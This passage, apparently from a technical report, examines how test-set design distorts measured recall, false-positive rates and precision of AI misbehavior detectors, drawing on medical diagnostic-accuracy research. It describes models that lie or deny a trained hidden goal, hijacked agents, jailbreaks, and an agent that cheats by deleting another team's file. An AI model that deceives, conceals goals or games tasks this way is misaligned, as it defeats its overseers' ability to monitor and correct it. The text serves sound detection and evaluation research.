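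Elie and Coste use the term "spectrum bias" when the variation also changes the likelihood ratios, and therefore what a doctor can infer about the patient from a test result. The likelihood ratio for a detector's alert is its recall divided by its false-positive rate. Suppose a detector has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 8% in one product, and 40% and 4% in another. The ratio is 10 in both, so at the same base rate its alerts are equally precise. A team that checked only the alerts would see no difference, even though the detector misses three times as large a share of the misbehavior in the second product.

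Many medical studies recruit sick and healthy people separately, as AI developers do when they combine red-team attacks with ordinary user logs. Rutjes (2005), in *Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies*, accepts this for early research on a new test. For an overall evaluation of a test's clinical performance, Rutjes recommends that such studies closely imitate ones that test a single group of patients.

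*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* points to two reviews that measured how much flawed designs inflate accuracy, one by Lijmer and colleagues (1999) and one by Rutjes and colleagues (2006). Both used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result among the sick divided by the odds among the healthy:

diagnostic odds ratio = [R / (1 − R)] / [F / (1 − F)]

| Review | Evidence | Flawed design | Inflation of the odds ratio | 95% interval |
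|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lijmer and colleagues | 218 evaluations of tests | Sick patients and a separate control group | 3.0 times | 2.0–4.5 |
| Rutjes and colleagues | 487 studies | Severe cases and healthy controls | 4.9 times | 0.6–37.3 |

A detector with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10% has a diagnostic odds ratio of 81. If the test design had inflated that ratio threefold, the true ratio would be 27. If the whole error were in recall, the true recall would be 75% and the false-positive rate would still be 10%. If the error were split evenly between the two, recall would be about 84% and the false-positive rate about 16%.

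The 1999 estimate is more reliable. Only five studies in the 2006 review compared severe cases with healthy controls, and the interval is wide enough to include no inflation. Those five covered two medical problems, and the inflation was severe for a laboratory test for bacterial infection but much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse, so neither review provides a correction factor for AI detectors. The odds ratio also combines the effects of easy positives and easy negatives. According to the radiology paper, it can stay near its true value when errors in sensitivity and specificity have opposite effects.

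Some tests seem to be less affected. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* pooled nine studies, then dropped the four that had recruited controls whom nobody suspected of having the disease. The authors concluded that the test's overall performance had not materially changed. But with five studies left, the 95% interval for sensitivity ran from 59% to 92%, so the analysis could have missed a considerable difference. The four studies were also dropped because of their healthy participants, so excluding them provides little evidence about whether easy positives inflate recall.

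### What counts as a deceptive example

Researchers have no equivalent of a biopsy to confirm whether an AI model is being deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, and they identify three obstacles to obtaining them.

A deceptive act may be a reflex rather than a strategy. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale from research on animals to separate such cases. A stick insect's body fools predators without the insect doing anything. A dog that whines to go out when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens the door. Only the poker player, who bluffs because of what the opponent will believe, is deceiving strategically. A language model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably more like the dog. To test whether a model's deception is strategic, researchers would have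 to change what the target seems to believe and see whether the model's behavior changes.

A detector's recall on reflexive cases may therefore not hold for strategic deception. A test made of reflexive cases could also underrate a detector, since Smith and colleagues allow that a perfect detector of strategic deception might miss them.

The second obstacle is that the model may be role-playing. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, the model plays a secret service agent whom the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if writing a scene. Most of the models that Smith and colleagues asked rated MASK's prompts much less plausible than prompts from real developers. When they asked Gemini to guess the job of the person who wrote a MASK prompt, it often answered "AI safety researcher".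 They acknowledge that asking a model whether a prompt is realistic may itself draw attention to how artificial the prompt is.

The third obstacle is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very difficult to convince Gemini otherwise. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If Gemini really believed it was Qwen, its claim to be Qwen was honest. A test that labeled the claim a lie would understate the detector's recall, because it would count a miss when the detector correctly did not flag the claim.

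Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these obstacles and find none sufficient alone.

| Workaround | Advantage | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Detect statements the model believes false | Easier to provoke than strategic deception | Beliefs and role-play are still hard to judge |
| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | Clear when the model writes down an intent to deceive | Unwritten deception gets an honest label |
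| Fine-tune a model to lie or hold a chosen belief | Gives researchers more control | Training may create a reflex, or fail to instill the belief |
| Study deception outside constructed tests | Actions are better evidence of belief than words | More competing explanations, and perhaps no strategic cases |
| Rely on generalization from simple cases | Has worked elsewhere in machine learning | Nobody has the examples needed to check |

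The first workaround also leaves a gap in coverage, because a model can mislead by omission without saying anything false.

Smith and colleagues claim that nobody can yet test whether detectors work on strategic deception, not that the detectors will fail. A team with a narrower aim, such as catching agents that misreport their test results, can avoid much of the dispute by defining its target behavior. Smith and colleagues consider such targets useful and more tractable, but a detector that succeeds on one may still fail on strategic deception.

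### Deception probes on different kinds of lie

A probe's measured accuracy can depend heavily on which lies are in the test. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a standard probe on simple facts that a model stated under instructions to be honest or deceptive, then tested it on ten deception datasets. Its AUROC averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.374 on one part of MASK, which is worse than chance, to 0.984 on a game in which the instructions tell the model to lie.

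The researchers also trained probes on 80% of each dataset and tested them on the rest. The AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. A developer who tested only within one dataset would expect almost perfect detection everywhere. Choosing the best training prompt for each dataset raised the average from 0.689 to 0.797, but the researchers made that choice after seeing the results.

More access to a model's internals may not solve this problem. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested probes on kinds of lies absent from the probes' training data. Reading more of the model's layers did not always help, but using a larger probe continued to help.

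Pooling several kinds of lie can hide a detector's failure on one of them. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.98 for a lie detector on Llama-3.3-70B, but most of the lies in the test followed an added instruction to deceive. Only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive responses (4%) were spontaneous, and the detector flagged 2% of those. On a smaller Llama model, where 9% of the lies were spontaneous, the pooled AUROC was 0.94 and the detector flagged 9% of the spontaneous lies.

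A pooled AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind of lie, weighted by how common each kind is. A detector that ranked instructed lies perfectly and spontaneous ones at random would score 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.98 on the larger model's test. A detector could therefore reach the headline figure with no ability to detect spontaneous lies.

The researchers do not take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle. In one case, the response labeled deceptive disclosed a security failure in nearly the same words as the truthful response. Some of these labels may be wrong, so the true recall could be higher than 2%. Even so, a developer who expects spontaneous deception in deployment can't rely on results from instructed lies.

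A probe can also learn to recognize how the researchers provoked a lie. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions either as a helpful assistant or as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. In their first test, every false answer followed a character prompt and every true answer followed the ordinary prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. In the second test, true and false answers both followed the character prompt. The table gives AUROCs for four earlier probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

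| How the probe was trained | Different prompts | Same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| Truthful and deceptive answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |

The first two probes fell below chance. The last one barely changed, probably because the prompts in its training data didn't indicate which answers were deceptive. But its AUROC was only 0.032 on another test, in which the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong one followed it. This suggests that the probe had partly learned to detect disobedience.

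The researchers' own probe scored 0.976 on the same-prompt test. They had trained it partly on examples in which the model had to answer falsely to follow its instructions. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. This definition is practical, but it doesn't settle whether a model playing a flat-earther is lying.

Few of these papers report recall at a low false-positive rate, and the available figures vary enormously.

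| Test | AUROC | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentDecept*, false statements | 0.979 | 2% | 56.8% |
| *AgentDecept*, false statements | 0.979 | 1% | 18.9% |
| *AgentDecept*, all three kinds of deception | 0.943 | 2% | 35.9% |
| *Telling FIBS*, denial to a business customer | 0.997 | 2% | 94% |
| *Telling FIBS*, denial to a free user | 0.75 | 2% | 2% |

*AgentDecept* (2026) covers falsification, concealment and equivocation by agents under pressure. The researchers fed transcripts of Gemini agents to another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied probes to that model's activations. Halving the permitted false-positive rate cut recall by two thirds. The researchers measured false positives per turn but recall per transcript.

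The last two rows come from the model organism that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained to promote a fictional cloud provider to business customers. With free users, the model behaved normally. When asked about the goal, it told both groups that it had no such goal, but the probe caught only 2% of the denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it talks to a free user. If so, those denials are honest and the low recall isn't a failure. This is the third obstacle that Smith and colleagues describe, so the same result can count for or against the detector.

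Some of the high scores in *Telling FIBS* also come from clear cases. To test probes on politically censored answers, the researchers had another model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for deception. They used answers rated above 90 as positives and those below 10 as negatives, and left out the rest. All four probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. This is good evidence that probes can recognize blatant censorship, but like a medical study that compares severe cases with healthy controls, it doesn't show how well they handle borderline cases.

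### Near-copies of the same attack

Red teams often produce many versions of one successful attack by rewording it, translating it or changing the topic. A large test set may then contain few distinct attacks. Statisticians estimate the effective number of independent examples as

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of examples, m is the number of versions of each attack, and ρ measures how strongly the detector's results on versions of the same attack agree, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (always).

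Suppose a test has 1,000 positives, made up of 20 versions each of 50 attacks. If the correlation ρ between detection results for versions of the same attack is 0.5, the test is as informative as one with about 95 independent positives. If the detector always catches either all versions of an attack or none, the test is only as informative as one with 50. At a recall of 80%, the margin of error would be 8 percentage points in the first case and 11 in the second. Treating all 1,000 positives as independent would give a margin of 2.5 points.

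Copies inflate measured recall more when they fall on both sides of the split between training and test data. If a developer randomly assigns 80% of these examples to training, an average of 16 of the 20 versions of each attack go into training and four into the test. A detector might catch 98% of new versions of attacks it has trained on but only 60% of new attacks. Its measured recall would be about 98% with the random split, but about 60% if the developer kept all versions of each attack on the same side.

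Shared templates could have the same effect. Natarajan and colleagues' near-perfect scores within single datasets may be partly due to similarly worded scenarios in both halves. Prior correction also requires examples to be selected independently at random, and copies are not independent.

The remedy is to treat each attack, scenario or question as the unit, both when splitting the data and when calculating margins of error. *Telling FIBS* does this when testing whether probes detect that a hint has changed a model's answer. The researchers sampled each prompt up to 16 times and calculated intervals by resampling whole questions. In their political censorship experiment, they sampled answers to just 90 questions, in batches of 25 per question, but resampled individual answers, so those intervals are probably too narrow.

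Keeping some copies in the test set is sometimes right, because attackers copy each other too. If one attack accounts for half the misuse in deployment, it should get half the weight when recall is measured. But the share of copies in a test set usually reflects how many versions the red team happened to write.

### When tests are harder than deployment

Red-team examples can also be harder to detect than ordinary misbehavior, in which case the measured recall is too low. Experts may spend days disguising a request that most users would type plainly. Suppose a detector catches 95% of plain requests and 50% of expertly disguised ones. A test of only disguised requests would give a recall of 50%. If 90% of harmful requests in deployment are plain and the rest are expertly disguised, recall in deployment is 90.5%.

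In the 2006 medical review, studies that chose patients by a doctor's referral for the test had diagnostic odds ratios about half as large (interval 0.3 to 0.9) as those of studies that chose patients by their symptoms. The reviewers speculated that patients whom doctors strongly suspect of having a disease may skip the test, which would remove easy positives from the sample. A red team that keeps only attempts that got past a model's existing safeguards also removes easy positives.

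Researchers sometimes make deception tests harder on purpose. For most of their main results, Hollinsworth and colleagues removed the model's written reasoning, and in the hint experiment they discarded responses that mentioned the hint. When they kept the reasoning in the hint experiment, AUROC rose for every probe on both models they tried. Smith and colleagues observe that current models usually write out their intentions when they deceive in complicated ways. A monitor that can read this reasoning may therefore do better in deployment than in a test without it, though future models may learn not to write out such plans.

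Even when average recall is higher in deployment than in the test, a team may care most about disguised requests. In the example with 90.5% recall, they make up a tenth of harmful requests but more than half of those the detector misses, and the people who send them may be the most capable of doing damage.

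## How the choice of harmless examples changes the false-positive rate

When misbehavior is rare, nearly all of a detector's alerts come from harmless cases, so an error in the false-positive rate distorts precision far more than an equal error in recall. Testers can also get the false-positive rate wrong by a much larger factor than recall. In the earlier example of overt and subtle misbehavior, the drop in recall lowers the odds that an alert is true by about 40%. For ProtectAI v2, the difference in false-positive rate between ordinary web pages and one benchmark's tool outputs would reduce those odds by a factor of more than 130.

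### Harmless traffic as a mixture

Suppose harmless traffic consists of k kinds. If a₁ to a_k are their shares, which add up to 1, and F₁ to F_k are the detector's false-positive rates on each kind, the rate in deployment is

F = a₁F₁ + a₂F₂ + … + a_kF_k

The table applies this to an imaginary chatbot and a detector of cyberattack requests.

| Kind of harmless traffic | Share | False-positive rate | Contribution |
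|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 90% | 0.1% | 0.090% |
| Coding | 9% | 0.5% | 0.045% |
| Security questions | 1% | 20% | 0.200% |
| All | 100% | | 0.335% |

Security questions make up 1% of the traffic and cause 60% of the false alerts. With 90% recall and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the detector's precision is 21%. A developer would expect 47% after testing it only on ordinary chat, or 0.4% after testing it only on security questions.

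A developer who knows each kind's share of harmless traffic can correct either estimate by testing each kind separately and applying the formula. These shares are much easier to estimate than the share of misbehavior that is subtle, because harmless traffic is plentiful. However, an untested kind that makes up 1% of harmless traffic could add up to one percentage point to the false-positive rate, which would be three times the total in the table.

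### Easy negatives

Developers often take their harmless examples from whatever text is at hand, such as general chat, and compare them with attacks about a specialized subject. A detector can then keep its false-positive rate low just by recognizing the subject. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, medical studies that recruit patients and controls separately tend to choose the "healthiest of the healthy" as controls, which inflates specificity. Such studies can leave out people with conditions that resemble the disease, who are likely to cause many of the false alarms in a clinic.

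An example from business data shows the size of the effect. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) tests programs that predict from two company names whether the companies belong to the same group. One simple program, which compares the names' three-letter sequences, wrongly matched 0.0% of random pairs, 3.2% of pairs that had passed a rough preliminary filter, and 4.6% of pairs that shared a distinctive word. In practice, companies run the filter first, so random pairs never reach the program.

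AI developers who chain detectors together face the same problem. Suppose a language-model monitor flags 0.3% of harmless traffic when tested on all of it, but in deployment a probe passes it only the most suspicious 8%. If all the monitor's false alarms fall within that 8%, its false-positive rate on the cases it receives is 3.75%. A team that applied the 0.3% rate to those cases would get more than ten times as many false alarms as it expected.

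### Hard negatives in the Gemini probe study

Testers add hard negatives, which are harmless examples that resemble the misbehavior, to avoid understating a detector's false-positive rate. Kramár and colleagues, who built probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, had security experts collect harmless requests that look like attacks, such as questions about how a historical breach happened and requests to review code for vulnerabilities. The researchers also generated multi-turn conversations that gradually move toward an attack but never become malicious. They report the false-positive rate on each kind separately from the rate on ordinary traffic.

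| Detector | Ordinary requests | Hard negatives | Multi-turn hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a monitor | 0.3% | 14.1% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a monitor | 0.2% | 6.7% | 13.1% |
| The researchers' chosen probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% |

On a test set split evenly between ordinary requests and single-turn hard negatives, Flash would have a false-positive rate of 7.2% and the probe 3.7%. If hard negatives were 1% of harmless traffic, Flash's rate would be 0.44% and the probe's 0.76%. The evenly split set would therefore overstate both rates and wrongly rank the probe ahead of Flash. Flash has the lower rate when hard negatives make up less than about 5% of harmless traffic.

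The false-positive rates on hard negatives are imprecise. The reported percentages imply about 149 single-turn examples and only 61 multi-turn ones. The probe's 11.5% would then be 7 false alarms out of 61, which is compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 22%.

Kramár and colleagues minimized a weighted average of error rates in which the error rate on ordinary traffic had 25 times the weight of the error rate on hard negatives. If both kinds of false alarm are equally bad, these weights amount to assuming that hard negatives make up about 4% of harmless traffic. Their validation data contained no hard negatives, so the weight on hard negatives affected the overall test score but not the choice of threshold.

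### Chemistry questions and production traffic

The false-positive rate can vary greatly even within one subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version of the Anthropic system that Cunningham and colleagues later improved. Sharma's team fine-tuned two copies of a small Claude model to block information about chemical weapons, one checking prompts and the other checking replies. They then measured how often the pair blocked harmless material.

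| Material | Blocked |
|---|---|
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark | 1.50% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a harder science benchmark | 26.05% |
| 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat | 3.4% |
| 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai | 0.38% |

The last two figures count only the refusals that the classifiers added to the main model's own. The main model had already refused 3.6% of the chemistry conversations. The production figure corresponds to about 19 conversations, and the classifiers may have been right to block some of them.

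If the classifiers flag users' advanced chemistry questions as often as GPQA's, the weighted sum implies that such questions make up at most about 1.5% of Claude.ai traffic. With a larger share, their false positives alone would exceed the overall 0.38%. GPQA therefore greatly overstates the false alarms a typical user would encounter. The production figure would understate false alarms in a product for chemists. If a tenth of that product's harmless questions resembled GPQA's, they would add 2.6 percentage points to its false-positive rate.

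Sharma and colleagues attribute the high false-positive rate on GPQA to the classifiers' limited ability to interpret technical material. Larger classifiers generally had fewer false positives on chemistry questions at the same level of robustness.

Hard negatives were also useful in training. Sharma and colleagues wrote a list of permitted topics, including household chemicals and high-school chemistry, and generated harmless examples from it. Adding these examples improved robustness by more than 40%, because the classifiers could catch more attacks without exceeding the allowed rate of false positives. But they left out the "benign" examples from their automated red teaming, which were so close to the forbidden categories that they made the training data noisier. In a test set, a negative like that may be a mislabeled positive, and a detector that correctly flags it would be scored as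 making a false positive.

### Matched pairs

Matching firms by size hid the effect of size in the earlier bankruptcy example. In AI test sets, matching can raise or lower the false-positive rate.

The measured false-positive rate will be too high if matching harmless examples to attacks removes differences that would help the detector in deployment. Suppose every attack on an agent involves passwords or access tokens, but only 2% of harmless sessions do. A detector flags 5% of the harmless sessions that involve them and 0.1% of the rest. In a matched sample, every harmless session involves them too, so the measured rate is 5%. In deployment, the rate is 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5%, or about 0.2%, which is 25 times lower.

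Medical researchers have noticed the same effect. *The Search for Clinically Useful Biomarkers of Complex Disease* explains that matching makes healthy controls more like patients in everything related to the matching factor, so a valid marker seems to perform worse than it does. The paper also describes "anti-matching", in which researchers deliberately choose controls who differ from the patients on known risk factors. This makes specificity look higher, much as comparing attacks with unrelated chat does.

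The measured false-positive rate will be too low if the harmful and harmless examples in each pair carry traces of how they were produced. If a language model writes both and puts a stock phrase into 90% of the harmful examples and none of the harmless ones, a detector that looks only for the phrase has a recall of 90% and no false positives on those pairs. But if the phrase appears in 2% of both harmful and harmless messages in real traffic, the detector's recall and false-positive rate there are both 2%, and its alerts are worthless. *PreAct-Bench* reports finding and editing out such traces in its own pairs, where the unethical plans contained telltale wording such as "frame as".

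### Detectors of hijacked agents

In their October 2026 study, *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki measured several of these effects on the same detectors. They first audited eleven evaluations of systems that look for hijacked or abnormal agents in records of their actions. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of each test set that included both classes. None of the evaluations varied that share, and only four reported a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. Six had no test on a second benchmark or data source. The audit was not a systematic review, so it may have missed some detectors.

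Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own tests on AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions in email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. It has 5,536 attacked sessions, 4,000 ordinary ones, 1,500 hard negatives and 1,500 sessions in which an attack failed. The main test used 831 attacked sessions, 600 ordinary ones and 225 hard negatives.

They trained several simple detectors:

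- A behavioral model uses ten features, such as the length of the session and the number of different tools the agent called.
- A combined model adds a count of how often the agent called each tool.
- A sequence model, a small neural network, also takes the order of the calls into account.
- A text classifier uses the words in the full record, including the text that tools returned to the agent.

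For these four, the researchers chose the threshold that caught 80% of the attacked sessions in the training data. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta that needs no training. It prompts a language model to judge whether each action serves a goal the user didn't set, and flags the session if any action does. The table gives precision for traffic in which 2% of sessions are hijacked and the negatives have the same mix as in the test.

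| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral model | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| Combined model | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| Text classifier | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

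The combined model raises about 12 false alerts for every true one. At the proportions of attacks in the audited evaluations, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision between 44% and 96%. The text classifier flagged none of the 825 negatives, but its precision could still be as low as 77%.

The combined model flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that resemble misbehavior. Hard negatives made up 27% of the harmless sessions in the test, and changing only that share can change the precision by a factor of three. The 1% row uses the weighted sum of the two false-positive rates.

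| Hard negatives among harmless sessions | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| 1% | 12.1% | 11.5% |
| 27% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| 100% | 38.7% | 3.9% |

If 1% of harmless sessions are hard negatives, they cause only about 3% of the combined model's false alerts, because the model also performs badly on ordinary sessions. Hard negatives can multiply a detector's overall false-positive rate by at most the ratio of its rate on hard negatives to its rate on ordinary sessions. That ratio is about 3 for the combined model and 47 for Gemini 2.5 Flash in the cyberattack test. Rare hard negatives therefore cause the largest relative increase for detectors that otherwise produce few false alerts.

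The false-positive rate also depends on whether failed attacks are labeled harmless. The combined model flagged 21.8% of them. A team looking for hijacked agents would count those alerts as false positives, but a team that wants to know about attempted attacks would find them useful.

### Traces of how a benchmark was made

The text classifier scored nearly perfectly on the first benchmark but lower on a second, AgentDojo, which contains recorded runs by five commercial models. Abbasi and colleagues used 2,294 hijacked runs and 392 harmless ones from it. The table gives AUROCs.

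| Detector | Within AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDrift, tested on AgentDojo | Within AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined model | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Text classifier | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |

None of the three detectors did better than chance on AgentDojo after training on AgentDrift. The same kinds of detector can do well on AgentDojo if they train on it (last column), so the benchmark isn't simply too difficult.

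This happens because both benchmarks use different wording in their attacked and harmless examples. In AgentDrift, each category of session has its own template. The string "2026" appears in 74% of ordinary training sessions, 5% of attacked ones and none of the hard negatives. Removing all digits barely changed the text classifier's AUROC, because many other words in the templates separate the categories equally well. In AgentDojo, five fixed attack phrases appear in 99.6% of hijacked runs and in no harmless run. A classifier can therefore score almost perfectly on either benchmark without learning anything about how a hijacked agent behaves.

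AlignmentCheck did transfer to AgentDojo, where its AUROC was 0.930 with Llama and 0.934 with Claude, although Meta had also evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, which may have helped. Its false-positive rate still depended heavily on the choice of harmless runs. With Claude, it flagged 3.8% of harmless runs on AgentDojo and 31.3% on AgentDrift. If 2% of runs were attacks, its precision would be 32% with AgentDojo's harmless runs and 5.4% with AgentDrift's.

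Routine data cleaning can change which harmless examples a test includes. Abbasi and colleagues removed AgentDojo runs with fewer than two tool calls, which took out 38% of the harmless runs and 3% of the hijacked ones. As a result, short harmless runs are scarcer in the test than in the original recordings.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) found similar traces in data for detecting malicious prompts. He combined 18 datasets, which together held about 105,000 examples. Most of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could often label an example correctly by recognizing which dataset it came from. A classifier trained to identify the dataset from a language model's internal features was right 96.6% of the time.

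Fomin's probes had an AUROC of 0.996 when he split each dataset between training and test. When he held out each dataset in turn and trained on the others, the AUROC over all the held-out examples fell to 0.912. Part of this drop may come from combining scores from many separately trained probes, since a score of 0.7 from one may not mean the same as 0.7 from another. But accuracy within individual datasets also fell, by up to 25 percentage points, including on datasets with both classes. Neither giving the classes equal weight in training nor using several standard methods for making models less dependent on their data source eliminated the drop.

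### When inputs get longer

Harmless test examples can also differ in length from those in real use. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They made the long prompts by adding whole code repositories to short harmless and malicious requests. The probes failed in opposite ways, depending on how they combined token scores.

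| Probe | Short ordinary requests flagged | Long ordinary requests flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Learned weighted average (attention) | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention probe, switched to maximum scores | 1.9% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
| Trained on maximum scores | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
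| Chosen probe (maximum over short windows) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |

The first two probes missed long attacks because averaging the token scores dilutes a short request. Using the maximum score instead makes false alerts more likely on long harmless prompts, since every extra token is another chance of a high score by accident. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens would trigger an alert 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens would do so 59% of the time.

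The false-positive rate alone isn't enough to judge a detector. The attention probe flagged no long harmless requests, but it also flagged almost no long harmful ones.

The probe Kramár and colleagues chose averages scores within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It worked about as well on long prompts as a probe trained on them, and training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The fix depended on testing long harmless prompts and long attacks as separate categories, because a random sample of traffic might contain too few of either to reveal the problem.

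### Why a threshold gives a different rate in use

If a developer sets a detector's threshold so that 1% of a set of harmless examples reach it, they can count on a false-positive rate of about 1% only for similar examples. If harmless traffic in deployment scores higher, or its scores vary more, a larger share of it will cross the same threshold.

The table shows the effect for scores that follow a bell curve.

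| Intended rate | Average score higher by half a standard deviation | Average score higher by one standard deviation | Spread 1.5 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.6% | 25.9% | 13.6% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 9.2% | 6.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 2.0% |

When harmless examples score closer to the threshold, the false-positive rate grows by a larger factor if the threshold is strict. A shift of one standard deviation toward the threshold multiplies a 5% rate by about five and a 0.1% rate by about 18. Detectors for rare misbehavior need strict thresholds, so their false-positive rates are especially sensitive to small differences between test and deployment traffic.

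In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested five jailbreak detectors that use a language model's internal signals, on four language models. They set thresholds to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a collection of curated instructions, then applied them to harmless prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless prompts in ToxicChat, depending on the language model. If the scores follow a bell curve, that corresponds to a shift of roughly half to one standard deviation. On WildChat, the rate was above 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and language model.

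Chance can't explain most of this. The researchers used only 200 Dolly prompts to set each threshold, so some error was inevitable, but they calculated that the false-positive rate should rarely have exceeded about 9%. Thresholds based on 200 ToxicChat prompts also gave MTK lower false-positive rates. A more likely cause is that MTK compares each prompt with a bank of examples that included other Dolly prompts. New Dolly prompts therefore scored as unusually harmless, which made the threshold too low for harmless prompts from other sources.

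Resetting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the false-positive rate back close to 5%, but MTK then detected fewer attacks. With Llama-2 as the language model, its average detection rate over twelve kinds of jailbreak fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The earlier threshold, which gave the 96.5% figure, had also flagged 23.6% of harmless ToxicChat prompts. Reporting 96.5% detection at a 5% false-positive rate would have overstated MTK's performance for real users, because the 5% was measured on harmless examples that didn't represent their prompts.

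A small change in the threshold can also change the detection rate sharply. For one kind of jailbreak on Llama-2, the detection rate rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, because nearly all those attacks had similar scores.

Different tasks can need different thresholds even when the detector works on all of them. *SpecGuard* (2026) looks for hidden triggers in a language model by measuring how often the model agrees with words a smaller model proposes. Agreement is high on structured tasks and lower and more variable on summaries, where many continuations are reasonable. Triggered prompts had lower average agreement than harmless prompts in every task, but a threshold suited to one task could be badly wrong for another. The paper recommends setting the threshold using representative traffic from the deployment.

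New tools have a similar effect on detectors of hijacked agents. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names in their AgentDrift test, the sequence model's false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Its training data had contained no unknown tools. Hiding 20% of tool names at random during training kept the rate between 5.3% and 7.0%, regardless of how many names were hidden in the test.

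In Shire and Kim's experiments, model updates shifted probes' false-positive rates while barely changing AUROC. They also compared ways to detect these shifts. In their first group of updates, a check based on AUROC caught 1.9% of the cases in which a probe's false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved. Another check, which estimated the new rate from the average and spread of scores on stored harmless prompts, caught 91.8% of these cases and correctly cleared 89.8% of the unaffected ones.

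Resetting a threshold is easier when misbehavior is rare, because a team can use unlabeled traffic and treat nearly all of it as harmless. The share of traffic flagged then approximates the false-positive rate. If 1 in 1,000 cases is misbehavior and the detector catches 80% of it, a threshold that flags 1% of all traffic has a false-positive rate of 0.92%. The approximation fails when the intended false-positive rate is close to the base rate of misbehavior. A threshold that flags 0.1% of the same traffic, again with 80% recall, has a false-positive rate of only 0.02%. This is a fifth of the rate the team intended, so the detector will miss some misbehavior that it would have caught at the intended rate.

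## Measuring the base rate and precision by auditing real traffic

A team can measure a detector's precision on its own traffic by reviewing a random sample of alerts. Measuring the base rate and recall takes more work, because someone also has to look for misbehavior among the cases the detector did not flag.

### Why the base rate is hard to know

The base rate of misbehavior depends on how misbehavior is defined, the unit of counting, the users and the version of the model.

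Definitions vary even for something as specific as cheating on a task. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts an agent as cheating if it leaves the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. The security company Gray Swan uses a broader definition that also covers reaching a goal in a way that undermines that goal, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one of Gray Swan's tests, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. If no written rule protected that file, the deletion might count as cheating under Gray Swan's definition but not under UK AISI's.

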